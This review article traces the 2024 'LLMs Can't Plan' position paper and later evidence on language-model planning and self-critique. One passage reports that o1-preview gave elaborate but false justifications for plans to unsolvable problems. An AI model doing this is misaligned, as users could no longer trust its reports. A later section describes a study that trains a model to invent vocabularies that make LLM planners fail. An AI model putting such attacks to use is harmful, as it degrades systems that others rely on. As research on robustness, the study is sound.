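# "LLMs Can't Plan": the 2024 position paper by Kambhampati and co-authors, and the evidence since

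## What the paper claims and what it means by planning

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have written search programs for it since the early 1970s. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token, roughly the next fragment of a word, in a text. It was not designed to plan, but by 2023 many papers had reported that LLMs could. In *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) disputed those reports. All eight authors worked at Arizona State University, and they published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. It appeared in a track that ICML opened that year for position papers. The track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), explained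 in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* that reviewers would judge submissions mainly on whether they argued a compelling perspective, and not on new results.

Most of the paper's evidence comes from experiments that the group had already published. Subbarao Kambhampati, the first author, is a planning researcher and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he recalled that in the summer of 2022, when most claims about reasoning in LLMs were still anecdotal, the group gave OpenAI's GPT-3 problems modelled on those of the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The results contradicted the anecdotes. The group wrote them up in a workshop paper called *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, repeated the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, and made the case in a tutorial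 at that year's main planning conference. The acknowledgements of the 2024 paper credit "talks, tutorials and twitter threads", which partly explains its tone (LLMs are "n-gram models on steroids"). Its newest results are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They predate reasoning models, which are LLMs further trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate tokens before they answer.

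### A position between two others

Kambhampati and colleagues disagree with two camps. The first thinks LLMs can plan if prompted well, for instance by being asked to write out their steps or criticise their own drafts. The second expects much less of them, and uses them to translate a problem from English into formal notation for a conventional solver to solve. Kambhampati and colleagues object that this treats LLMs as "glorified translators", wastes what they have learned from the web, and limits problems to those the solver's notation can express and its search can handle.

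"LLMs Can't Plan" argues that an LLM is an approximate source of knowledge, with no guarantee that its output is correct. It can guess candidate plans, help an expert write down the rules of a domain, or help a user fill in a vague request, provided that something outside the model checks the plans. The paper calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo.

The argument had some urgency because developers were rushing to build LLM agents. Kambhampati and his co-authors thought people who were enthusiastic about agents often confused acting with planning. A model may be able to call a booking service and still make a series of calls that leaves the traveller in the wrong city.

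### Planning problems and valid plans

The paper takes its idea of planning from the automated planning community, and in particular from what that community calls classical planning, in which every fact is known and every action has a certain outcome. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, write a classical planning problem as a triple P = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain lists the facts that can hold and the actions that can change them. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before anyone can take it, and two kinds of effect: add(a), the facts it makes true, and del(a), the facts it makes false. If every precondition of a holds in state s, then taking a leads to the state

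s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old facts minus the deleted ones plus the added ones. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if the first action is executable in I, each later action is executable in the state that the previous one leaves behind, and all the conditions in G hold at the end.

Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation since 1998. A classical planner is a program that reads a PDDL problem and searches for a plan. Planning researchers care whether a planner is sound, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, and complete, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists.

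This definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call planning. Kambhampati and co-authors chose it for concreteness, and researchers still use it to test language models. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, because a program can generate problems of this kind, vary their difficulty and check the answers.

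### Three blocks

The best-known test domain is Blocksworld. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and a hand moves them one at a time using four actions. The last column of the table gives the names of these actions in a disguised version of the domain, discussed below.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false | Disguised name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | attack |
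| put down x | holding x | x is clear, x is on the table, hand is empty | holding x | succumb |
| stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | overcome |
| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | feast |

"Clear" means that nothing sits on the block and the hand is not holding it. Suppose block C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

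If the hand takes the two subgoals one after the other, in either order, it has to undo the first to achieve the second. To get A onto B, it unstacks C from A, puts C down, picks up A and stacks it on B. But then it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. If it starts with B instead, it can put B on C in two actions, but C is still on A, so it has to dismantle the three-block tower to reach A.

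A valid plan works on both subgoals together:

1. unstack C from A
2. put down C
3. pick up B
4. stack B on C
5. pick up A
6. stack A on B

The first two steps free A, which serves the subgoal about A. The plan then puts B on C before returning to A. Planners of the early 1970s that finished one subgoal before starting the next could not produce this ordering. Gerald Sussman described the difficulty in his doctoral research, and the puzzle is now called the Sussman anomaly. In *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, a talk from the spring before the ICML paper, Kambhampati (2024) used it as his opening example of a problem on which LLMs "seem to fall flat".

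The puzzle is difficult because of subgoal interaction, which occurs when an action that achieves one part of the goal undoes or blocks another. A planner therefore can't rely on solving the parts separately and joining the results, because the order of the actions matters and a list of individually sensible steps may be impossible to carry out.

Six actions is also the minimum here, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A longer plan can still be valid. Someone who stacked A on B too early could put A back on the table and carry on, reaching the same tower in ten actions. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always works, and Kambhampati noted that the resulting plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Finding a valid plan and finding a shortest plan are therefore different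 tasks, and Valmeekam and colleagues score them separately in PlanBench. In one of their sample problems, red sits on blue, yellow sits on orange, and the goal is orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, then red to the table, and then put orange on red. Red didn't need to move, so four actions would have been enough. GPT-4's six-action plan is valid and counts as a success, but it would fail the separate test that asks for a shortest plan. The claim that LLMs cannot plan concerns the easier task of finding any valid plan.

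### Checking a plan

Checking the six steps takes no search. A checker starts from the initial state, confirms that the preconditions of step 1 hold, applies its effects, does the same for each remaining step, and compares the final state with the goal. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe VAL, the program usually used for this. They first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it validated several thousand plans.

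In the failed attempt above, the hand stacks A on B and then tries to pick up B. VAL would stop at that fifth action and report that its precondition is not met because B is not clear. If the attempt ended after the fourth action, every step would be executable, but VAL would still reject the plan because B is not on C in the final state. VAL can also suggest repairs.

VAL is a sound verifier, meaning it never accepts a plan that is invalid under the description of the world it is given. If the PDDL file for Blocksworld left out the condition that the hand must be empty, VAL would approve a plan in which the hand lifts two blocks at once.

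### Knowing about planning and producing a plan

Kambhampati and colleagues use subgoal interaction to explain why so many other researchers had concluded that LLMs can plan. They argue that solving a planning task takes both planning knowledge and the ability to assemble that knowledge into a sequence of steps that don't interfere with each other. Planning knowledge includes which actions exist, what they require and bring about, and the standard recipes for familiar tasks. LLMs have a great deal of this knowledge. Their example is a wedding plan, for which a model will write a sensible list with a venue, a caterer and invitations. The list looks like a plan, but nobody runs it through a checker, and the person organising the wedding does the actual planning by resolving clashes, such as a venue that is free only on a day when the caterer is not.

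Kambhampati and his co-authors argue that papers crediting LLMs with planning mostly use tasks with a single subgoal or subgoals that hardly interact, a world where mistakes matter little, or a person who keeps prompting until the plan comes out right. In the last case, a person who knows the answer may steer the model to it without meaning to. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

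The distinction is hard to apply because you can't tell from a correct plan how its author arrived at it. In Blocksworld, anyone who knows the rule "clear everything, then build from the bottom" can solve the three-block puzzle without discovering the interaction. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compared the problem to the old interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidate who answered it may have reasoned it out, but most later ones had seen the question before.

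The group gets around this by obfuscation, which replaces the names of actions, facts and objects but keeps the structure of the problem. In Mystery Blocksworld, "on" becomes "craves", "clear" becomes "province", "on the table" becomes "planet", "hand is empty" becomes "harmony" and "holding" becomes "pain". The three-block puzzle then begins with C craving A and asks for a state in which A craves B and B craves C. The solution is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A and overcome A from B. This is the same plan as before, and a classical planner finds it just as easily because its search doesn't use the names. A solver that relies on having read about blocks can no longer do so. Drew McDermott had already introduced disguised domains into the planning competition in 1998 to check that entrants did not depend on knowing a particular domain, according to Valmeekam,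 Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*.

### PlanBench and the three claims

The group turned its tests into a public benchmark, PlanBench. Its core is 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. They vary in the length of the shortest plan and in whether achieving one subgoal helps, hinders or doesn't affect the others. These problems are small by the standards of the field, because five blocks can form only 501 arrangements of stacks. The benchmark also has 285 problems in Logistics, a domain in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, and disguised versions of both domains that use misleading words or random strings. Besides producing plans, the tasks include verifying a given plan, predicting the state after a series of actions and replanning after an unexpected change. The benchmark has about 26,250 prompts in total.

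A typical prompt describes the actions and their restrictions in plain English, shows one solved problem, and then presents a new one. A program translates the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checks the resulting plan. If the program cannot extract a plan from the answer, the answer counts as wrong. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, supplies the reference solutions.

Tests like these put the model in what the authors call autonomous mode, where it produces a plan with no checker, solver or person correcting it along the way. VAL grades the finished plan and gives the model no feedback.

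The word "cannot" in the title covers two different statements. Sometimes the authors mean that an LLM gives no guarantee that its plan is valid. Elsewhere they mean that it does not plan at all, and only retrieves something close to plans in its training data. High scores on unfamiliar problems would count heavily against the second statement. They would leave the first standing, since even a model that has never yet failed comes with no proof that the next plan will work. With that ambiguity in mind, the position consists of three claims that one can test:

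- LLMs cannot generate executable plans in autonomous mode.
- LLMs cannot verify plans, and so cannot improve their own plans by criticising them.
- LLMs are useful in planning when sound external verifiers check the candidates they propose.

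## Can language models produce working plans?

"LLMs Can't Plan" argues from three premises that LLMs cannot generate plans. The first is that an LLM spends the same time on every token, so it cannot be reasoning in any principled way. The second is that it fails when someone renames the actions and objects in a problem, so it must be retrieving plans rather than working them out. The third is that step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning do little to fix this. The last two premises rest on experiments, which researchers have repeated on each new generation of models.

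### The evidence in 2024

To illustrate the first premise, Kambhampati and colleagues imagine asking an LLM whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, which means that a search for a proof will eventually succeed if the theorem follows but may run forever if it doesn't. An LLM that answers yes or no takes no longer on a hard case than on an easy one, so it can't be searching for a proof. In a footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues dismiss the objection that a model could write out its steps before answering, saying that this changes the prompt or the training.

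The evidence for the second premise comes from Mystery Blocksworld. The disguise doesn't affect a classical planner's performance, and it should have little effect on a model that worked from the stated rules.

GPT-4, the best model in the group's 2023 tests, produced valid plans only about 12% of the time, averaged over domains like those in the International Planning Competition. By 2024 some models did much better on plain Blocksworld. With no solved example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the 600 problems and GPT-4o solved 35.5%. On the disguised versions, none of the six models solved more than one problem without an example. With an example, GPT-4 did best, at 4.3%. The 59% score is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can't plan, so that claim depends mostly on the results from the disguised problems.

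Kambhampati and his co-authors report that fine-tuning had no major effect on planning performance. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt asks for intermediate steps or demonstrates them, was largely ineffective too. In the group's Blocksworld experiments, worked examples helped when they closely matched a narrow type of problem. The benefit shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, which suggests that the models had not learned the general procedure.

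### o1 and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months after the ICML conference. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, ran it on PlanBench that same month ("LRM" stands for large reasoning model). It solved nearly all the Blocksworld problems and more than half of the disguised ones. The journal version of the study, by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, added R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The group keeps a public leaderboard in its code repository, *LLMs and Planning*, from which these scores come:

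| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery, misleading words | Mystery, random names | 110 longer Blocksworld problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 10% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99.1% | 43.3% | 25.8% | 53.6% |

The longer problems have 6 to 20 blocks and need at least 20 steps. R1 solved more than twice as many of these as o1-preview did, but it solved fewer of the disguised problems. Length and unfamiliar names therefore seem to be partly separate difficulties.

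The group also gave o1-preview Blocksworld problems with goals that no plan can reach. It recognised 27% of them as unsolvable and wrote a complete plan for more than half. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, add that the models sometimes defended such plans with elaborate but false justifications. A classical planner that searches all the possible states can report that no plan exists.

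A hundred problems cost $42.12 to run on o1-preview, compared with $1.80 on GPT-4 and $2.07 on R1. On Blocksworld, o1-preview took about 40 seconds per problem, while the classical planner Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second on an old PC and solved every problem.

In their 2025 essay, Kambhampati and colleagues called the new models a clear improvement and "better generators" of candidate plans. But they thought that solving some of the simplest disguised problems was far from the robustness that real applications need.

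### Competition problems

PlanBench's main problem set had become too easy to distinguish between the best models, at least in its undisguised form. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in total, so that no model could have seen the answers. PlanBench's five-block problems never need more than 16 steps, whereas the new set includes problems with up to 477 blocks, and some plans are over 1,000 steps long.

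Each model received the PDDL files for a task, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners: LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. They then gave the models the same tasks with every name replaced by a random string. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a revised version adds Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

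| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 10 | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
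| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a maze) | 21 | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 15 | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 204 | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, more than any of the planners. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as the planner LAMA. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step plan for operating a lift.

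The top scores are close. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with real ones. Random names are unlikely to have helped, so differences of a few tasks are probably due to chance. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four, by a wide margin in Rovers. DecStar solved 227 tasks overall but was the best planner in Childsnack and Spanner. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. The models did especially well in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions. The results are stronger evidence that Gemini is about as good as the best planners than that it is better, but either way its score is far above 12%.

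With random names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 6%. GPT-5's total fell by 26%, and DeepSeek R1's fell by 41%, from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 went from 20 solved tasks to none.

Gemini often recognised the domains despite their disguised names, but this doesn't seem to explain its small loss. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it often identified a domain from its structure, such as the objects that an agent can push around a grid in Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never the other four domains. If recognition had been keeping the score up, the unrecognised domains should have lost a larger share of their successes. They lost 7 of 141, while the recognised domains lost 7 of 104.

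Recognizing the problem also wouldn't give a model the plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a familiar method, which is to put every block on the table and then build the stacks. It may well have learned that method from text, but it still had to apply it to a new arrangement and keep track of where the blocks were.

The comparison with planners depends on the limits that the researchers set. Each planner had 30 minutes, 8 GiB of memory and one CPU core per task, and would probably have solved more tasks with more time and memory. The planners typically solved a task within seconds. R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run, and the LLMs used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. Anyone who already has a problem in PDDL would have little reason to start with an LLM.

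Corrêa and colleagues also limited the test to finding any valid plan, as the 2024 position paper did. They excluded problems with durations and numerical quantities, as well as optimal planning, which requires finding a shortest plan. They write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

### Where reasoning models still fail

Random strings may not be the hardest replacement names for a language model to plan with. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to rename the terms in planning problems so that other models would fail to solve them. The small model proposed a vocabulary, a DeepSeek model tried to plan with it, and the small model received a reward each time the DeepSeek model failed. They used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed problem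 still had a solution.

The drops were large, even on simple tasks. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. With the original names and a plain prompt, a May 2025 version of R1 solved 83% of these problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved 93%. With the hostile names, they solved 14% and 16%, respectively. On Blocksworld, R1 fell from 89% to 33% and o4-mini from 92% to 40%. Random English words lowered scores less. With them, R1 still solved 73% of the door problems and 56% of the Blocksworld ones.

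When asked, the models could often work out what the disguised names meant. R1 guessed most of the ordinary meanings correctly from the rules, and when Obadinma and Zhu rewrote the problems using its guesses, it solved a high proportion of them. The models seem to have trouble working out the names and planning at the same time. The attack also worked on two open-weight models, but Obadinma and Zhu didn't try it on GPT-5 or any Gemini model. Random names reduced those models' performance much less than R1's, so R1's collapse is a poor guide to how they would do against the attack.

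Long plans cause a different kind of failure. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box between them. The player only has to keep pushing the box in the same direction. Yet R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all got steadily worse once the solution needed more than 25 moves.

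Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to miscounting the squares. If a model has a probability p of making an error at each square, its chance of getting through a corridor of length ℓ without error is roughly (1 − p)^ℓ. An error rate of 3% gives a 47% chance of success at 25 squares and 5% at 100. In an early version of the paper, they called the decline a sign of a "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the abstract of the published journal version, they describe accumulating errors that the model cannot recover from. This fits the experiment better, since a corridor tests counting much more than planning.

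The 25-move threshold doesn't hold for every model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested other models on the longest corridors, which have 90 to 100 squares. Without tools, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 76% and GPT-5 solved 34%. GPT-5-mini had solved about 13% in the original study.

La Malfa and colleagues also gave newer models the disguised Blocksworld problems from PlanBench. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%, but GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4 also failed about half of the ordinary Logistics problems, so the disguise can't fully explain its low score. Newer models are evidently not always better planners. An LLM, not VAL, judged these plans, and the score it gave the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by six percentage points between runs, which is much less than the gap between the two models.

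Huang and colleagues tested smaller open-weight models, of up to 27 billion parameters, on questions about parts of the planning process. The larger ones, and those that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. They were only a little better at judging which states an agent can ever reach, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Planners use these last two kinds of information to guide their search.

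### What has become of the premises

The point about constant time is roughly true of a single token. An LLM passes each new token through a fixed stack of layers, so a one-word answer gets one pass, however hard the question. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens, the network runs 10,000 times, and each run can use everything written so far as memory. In Blocksworld, for example, a model can write down where the blocks are after each move and read that back before choosing the next one. Total computation then depends on how much the model writes, so constant time per token no longer limits what the model can work out before it answers.

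In their 2025 essay, Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that this amounts to reasoning. They point out that ordinary chatbots also gave longer answers to some questions than to others, and that the number of tokens o1-preview wrote did not correspond to how much search a Blocksworld problem required. They also examined models that other researchers had trained on records of a search algorithm's steps. These models often wrote steps that the algorithm could not have taken, and still reached the right answer. So the intermediate text isn't a reliable account of how a model found its plan. Writing it still gives the model more computation, and later models do write more when a task is harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used far more tokens on the tasks with random names, sometimes hitting its limit of 65,536. Such a limit prevents a model from solving some problems, as a 30-minute limit does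 for a classical planner.

"LLMs Can't Plan" concluded that language models cannot reason in a principled way because they take constant time to produce each token. That conclusion is hard to maintain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 231 of 360 tasks without tools when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names in the tasks with random ones.

The retrieval premise was a reasonable reading of the 2024 scores. When a model solves 59% of the problems with one set of names and none with another, it is probably relying on the names. That inference no longer works for the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 new tasks with random names in domains it did not recognise, and it can't have retrieved those plans. The premise is still partly right, because every model that Corrêa and colleagues tested did worse overall without meaningful names, except for GPT-3.5, whose score was already too low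 to fall. R1 and o4-mini depend heavily on meaningful names. But a model can use names to help it reason without depending on them entirely. Kambhampati and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval, when the best score on random names in their own tests was 37%.

The third premise has held up worst. The experiments behind it were sound, but they covered the kinds of prompting and fine-tuning available in 2023 and 2024. Reasoning models combine much stronger forms of both. To train R1, DeepSeek had a model attempt each question several times, checked the final answers automatically, and reinforced the attempts that got them right. The 2025 essay itself notes that the resulting model has the same architecture as any other LLM and differs only in what it is likely to write. Even ordinary fine-tuning can work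 if the data are good enough. Other models trained on a reasoning model's checked outputs can match that model and sometimes outperform it.

This kind of training requires a program that can check the answers. The starting model must also get some answers right by itself, or there is nothing to reinforce. A program can easily check a plan for a PDDL problem, but not a plan for a wedding.

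## Can language models check their own plans?

Kambhampati and colleagues argued that LLMs can't make up for weak planning by checking their own plans, because LLMs are no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. In 2023 many researchers expected this approach, called self-critique, to work. The model would write a plan, find the mistake and try again until the plan worked, and might not need an outside program such as VAL to check it.

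Self-critique requires a model to judge whether a plan is valid, say what is wrong with it, and use that criticism to write a better plan. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested these three abilities separately in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The optimists borrowed their main argument from complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Checking a plan doesn't require a search either, so they argued that a model that is poor at planning might still be good at checking plans.

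Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the difficulty of a problem is irrelevant to a system that retrieves its answers. If a model judges a plan by recalling similar text, a quick checking procedure doesn't help, because the model isn't following it. They see no reason to expect useful criticism from a model unless its training data contain corrections as well as correct answers. They also conclude that a model can't improve itself by training on plans it has written and approved.

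This reply depends on the claim that LLMs retrieve. It also doesn't settle whether a prompt could get a model to follow the checking procedure, which turned out to matter a lot.

### The GPT-4 experiments

The Arizona State group first tested self-critique on plans in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, then responded to a separate prompt by judging whether the plan was valid and, if not, explaining why. Its criticism went into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds, and VAL graded the final plan. GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems in one attempt, 55% with self-critique and 88% when VAL checked the plans instead.

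Stechly and colleagues extended the test to Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They used 100 problems for each task. In the table, the external verifier is a program that also reports the first error it finds. The last two columns come from larger sets of proposed answers, which GPT-4 only had to judge.

| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | External verifier | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Correct answers GPT-4 rejected |
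|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. When it produced a correct colouring, the self-critique loop usually discarded it, prompted GPT-4 for another, and often ended with a wrong one. Self-critique could therefore do worse than a single attempt. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 also rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Its overall accuracy as a judge there was 79.6%, only slightly above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan, since 397 of the 500 were invalid.

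The exception is ordinary Blocksworld, where self-critique raised the score by 15 points. This doesn't fit the position paper's general claim that LLMs cannot improve this way. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the gain may come partly from having several attempts. That is possible, but more attempts help only if the judge tends to keep good plans or if later plans are better than the first.

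The main weakness in Blocksworld was that GPT-4 approved bad plans. In the 2023 experiment, 45 of the 100 final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had approved 38 of those. This makes it look more lenient than it was, because the loop stops at the first plan that GPT-4 approves, and the count leaves out invalid plans that it caught earlier. In the later study it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans. (The Blocksworld figures in that study are inconsistent. The error counts imply that GPT-4 judged 82% of plans correctly, but the stated accuracy is 72%.)

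GPT-4 was also bad at explaining what was wrong. It reported connections that weren't in the graph, and in planning it often made false claims about whether an action's preconditions held. It sometimes rejected an answer even after calculating it correctly. Given Game of 24 answers that were all correct, it calculated a result of 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct.

Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could use good criticism by having a program provide the feedback. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems when the feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also included the first error. In the other tasks, including the first error changed the score by at most two points. They conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, but the Blocksworld result suggests that it can matter when the domain is familiar to the model.

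### Google DeepMind's counter-experiment

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results from a similar loop in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 non-reasoning model. They gave it 16 solved problems, then had it write a plan and judge that plan itself. If it rejected the plan, they added the plan and the criticism to the next prompt, for up to ten rounds.

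The prompt for judging a plan contained the PDDL definition of the domain and told the model to do three things for each action:

1. Look up the action's preconditions in the definition.
2. Check whether they are met.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

VAL checks plans in essentially the same way. With the state written out, the model doesn't have to judge the ninth action from a vague impression of the first eight. In one five-block example, Gemini first planned to stack block 3 on block 2 and later pick up block 2. When it checked step nine, it found that block 2 was covered. It then planned to lift block 3 with block 5 on top of it, and caught that error too when it checked the new plan.

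On the 600 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, self-critique raised Gemini's score from 49.8% to 85.5%. The score reached 89.3% when Gemini judged each plan five times and the majority decided, and 91.5% when VAL served as a perfect judge. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique with voting raised the score from 22.3% to 37.8%, compared with 37.3% for VAL. That half-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the loop was now limited by Gemini's failure to write valid plans rather than by its judgement of them.

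With a simpler version of the method, GPT-4o's score on Blocksworld also rose from 42.8% to 64.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma 2, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, did not clearly improve.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the judging prompt to see which ones mattered. They used a different set of 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, on which Gemini's first attempts were right about 56% of the time.

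| What the judging prompt contained | Score after the last round |
|---|---|
| Domain definition, three-step procedure, eight worked checks, five votes | 84.6% |
| The same without voting | 79.7% |
| Domain definition and procedure, no worked checks | 79.5% |
| Procedure without the domain definition | 74.4% |
| An instruction to verify each action, without definition or procedure | 64.0% |
| A general instruction to verify the plan by chain of thought | 57.5% |

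Self-critique barely helped when the model had the weakest instructions. The model also approved plans sooner, so the whole run took about 3,400 calls, compared with 6,100 when the prompt included the definition and the procedure.

Differences in prompting largely explain why the two groups disagree. In the 2023 experiment, the judging prompt described the domain in English and didn't specify how GPT-4 should criticise the plan. When Bohnet and colleagues tried the Arizona group's English prompts on Gemini, self-critique raised the score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With chain of thought added, self-critique raised it from 20.3% to 29.7%. With chain of thought and PDDL instead of English, the score rose from 39.2% to 65.0%. The Arizona results were therefore real, but they depended on how the researchers asked the model to check.

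The DeepMind researchers supplied the checking procedure, which some may consider the hard part, but the procedure is the same for every PDDL domain and contains no hints about particular problems. Gemini had to apply it, and did so well enough to improve its plans even when the names were misleading. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only retrieve their verdicts.

Gemini still approved some invalid plans, its most common mistake as a judge, but it rarely rejected valid ones. The gap between self-critique and a perfect judge was wider on larger problems. On a test set with three to seven blocks, self-critique without worked checks or voting reached 79.5%, while the perfect judge reached 92.7%.

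### Critics in agents

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from adding critics to agents. They described 50 planning tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against hidden PDDL models. In one part, the models acted step by step, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. The researchers compared a basic agent, one with a critic (the same model reviewing each action before the agent took it), and one that recorded lessons from badly formed commands.

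Neither addition raised the success rate of any model. GPT-4o solved 40% of the solvable tasks as a basic agent and 35% with either addition. The critic barely reduced the share of attempts that ended in an impossible action, from 67% to 66%. It also made agents run out of allowed steps more often, because each rejected proposal used up a step.

The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. None is a reasoning model, and all were far behind the frontier when the study appeared in October 2026, by which time OpenAI had reached GPT-6. The researchers chose older models because the methods they were testing had been designed for such models. The study had only 40 solvable tasks, so a difference between agents had to be at least 22.5 points to be statistically significant after correction.

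The Barcelona study's results are compatible with DeepMind's. GPT-4o gained 21 points when it traced a complete plan through a formal definition, but nothing when it reviewed one action at a time from the agent's history. The study also tried Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own drafts, and found no clear gain. The researchers had limited the model's criticism to mechanical errors such as unknown names and bad formatting, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can judge plans.

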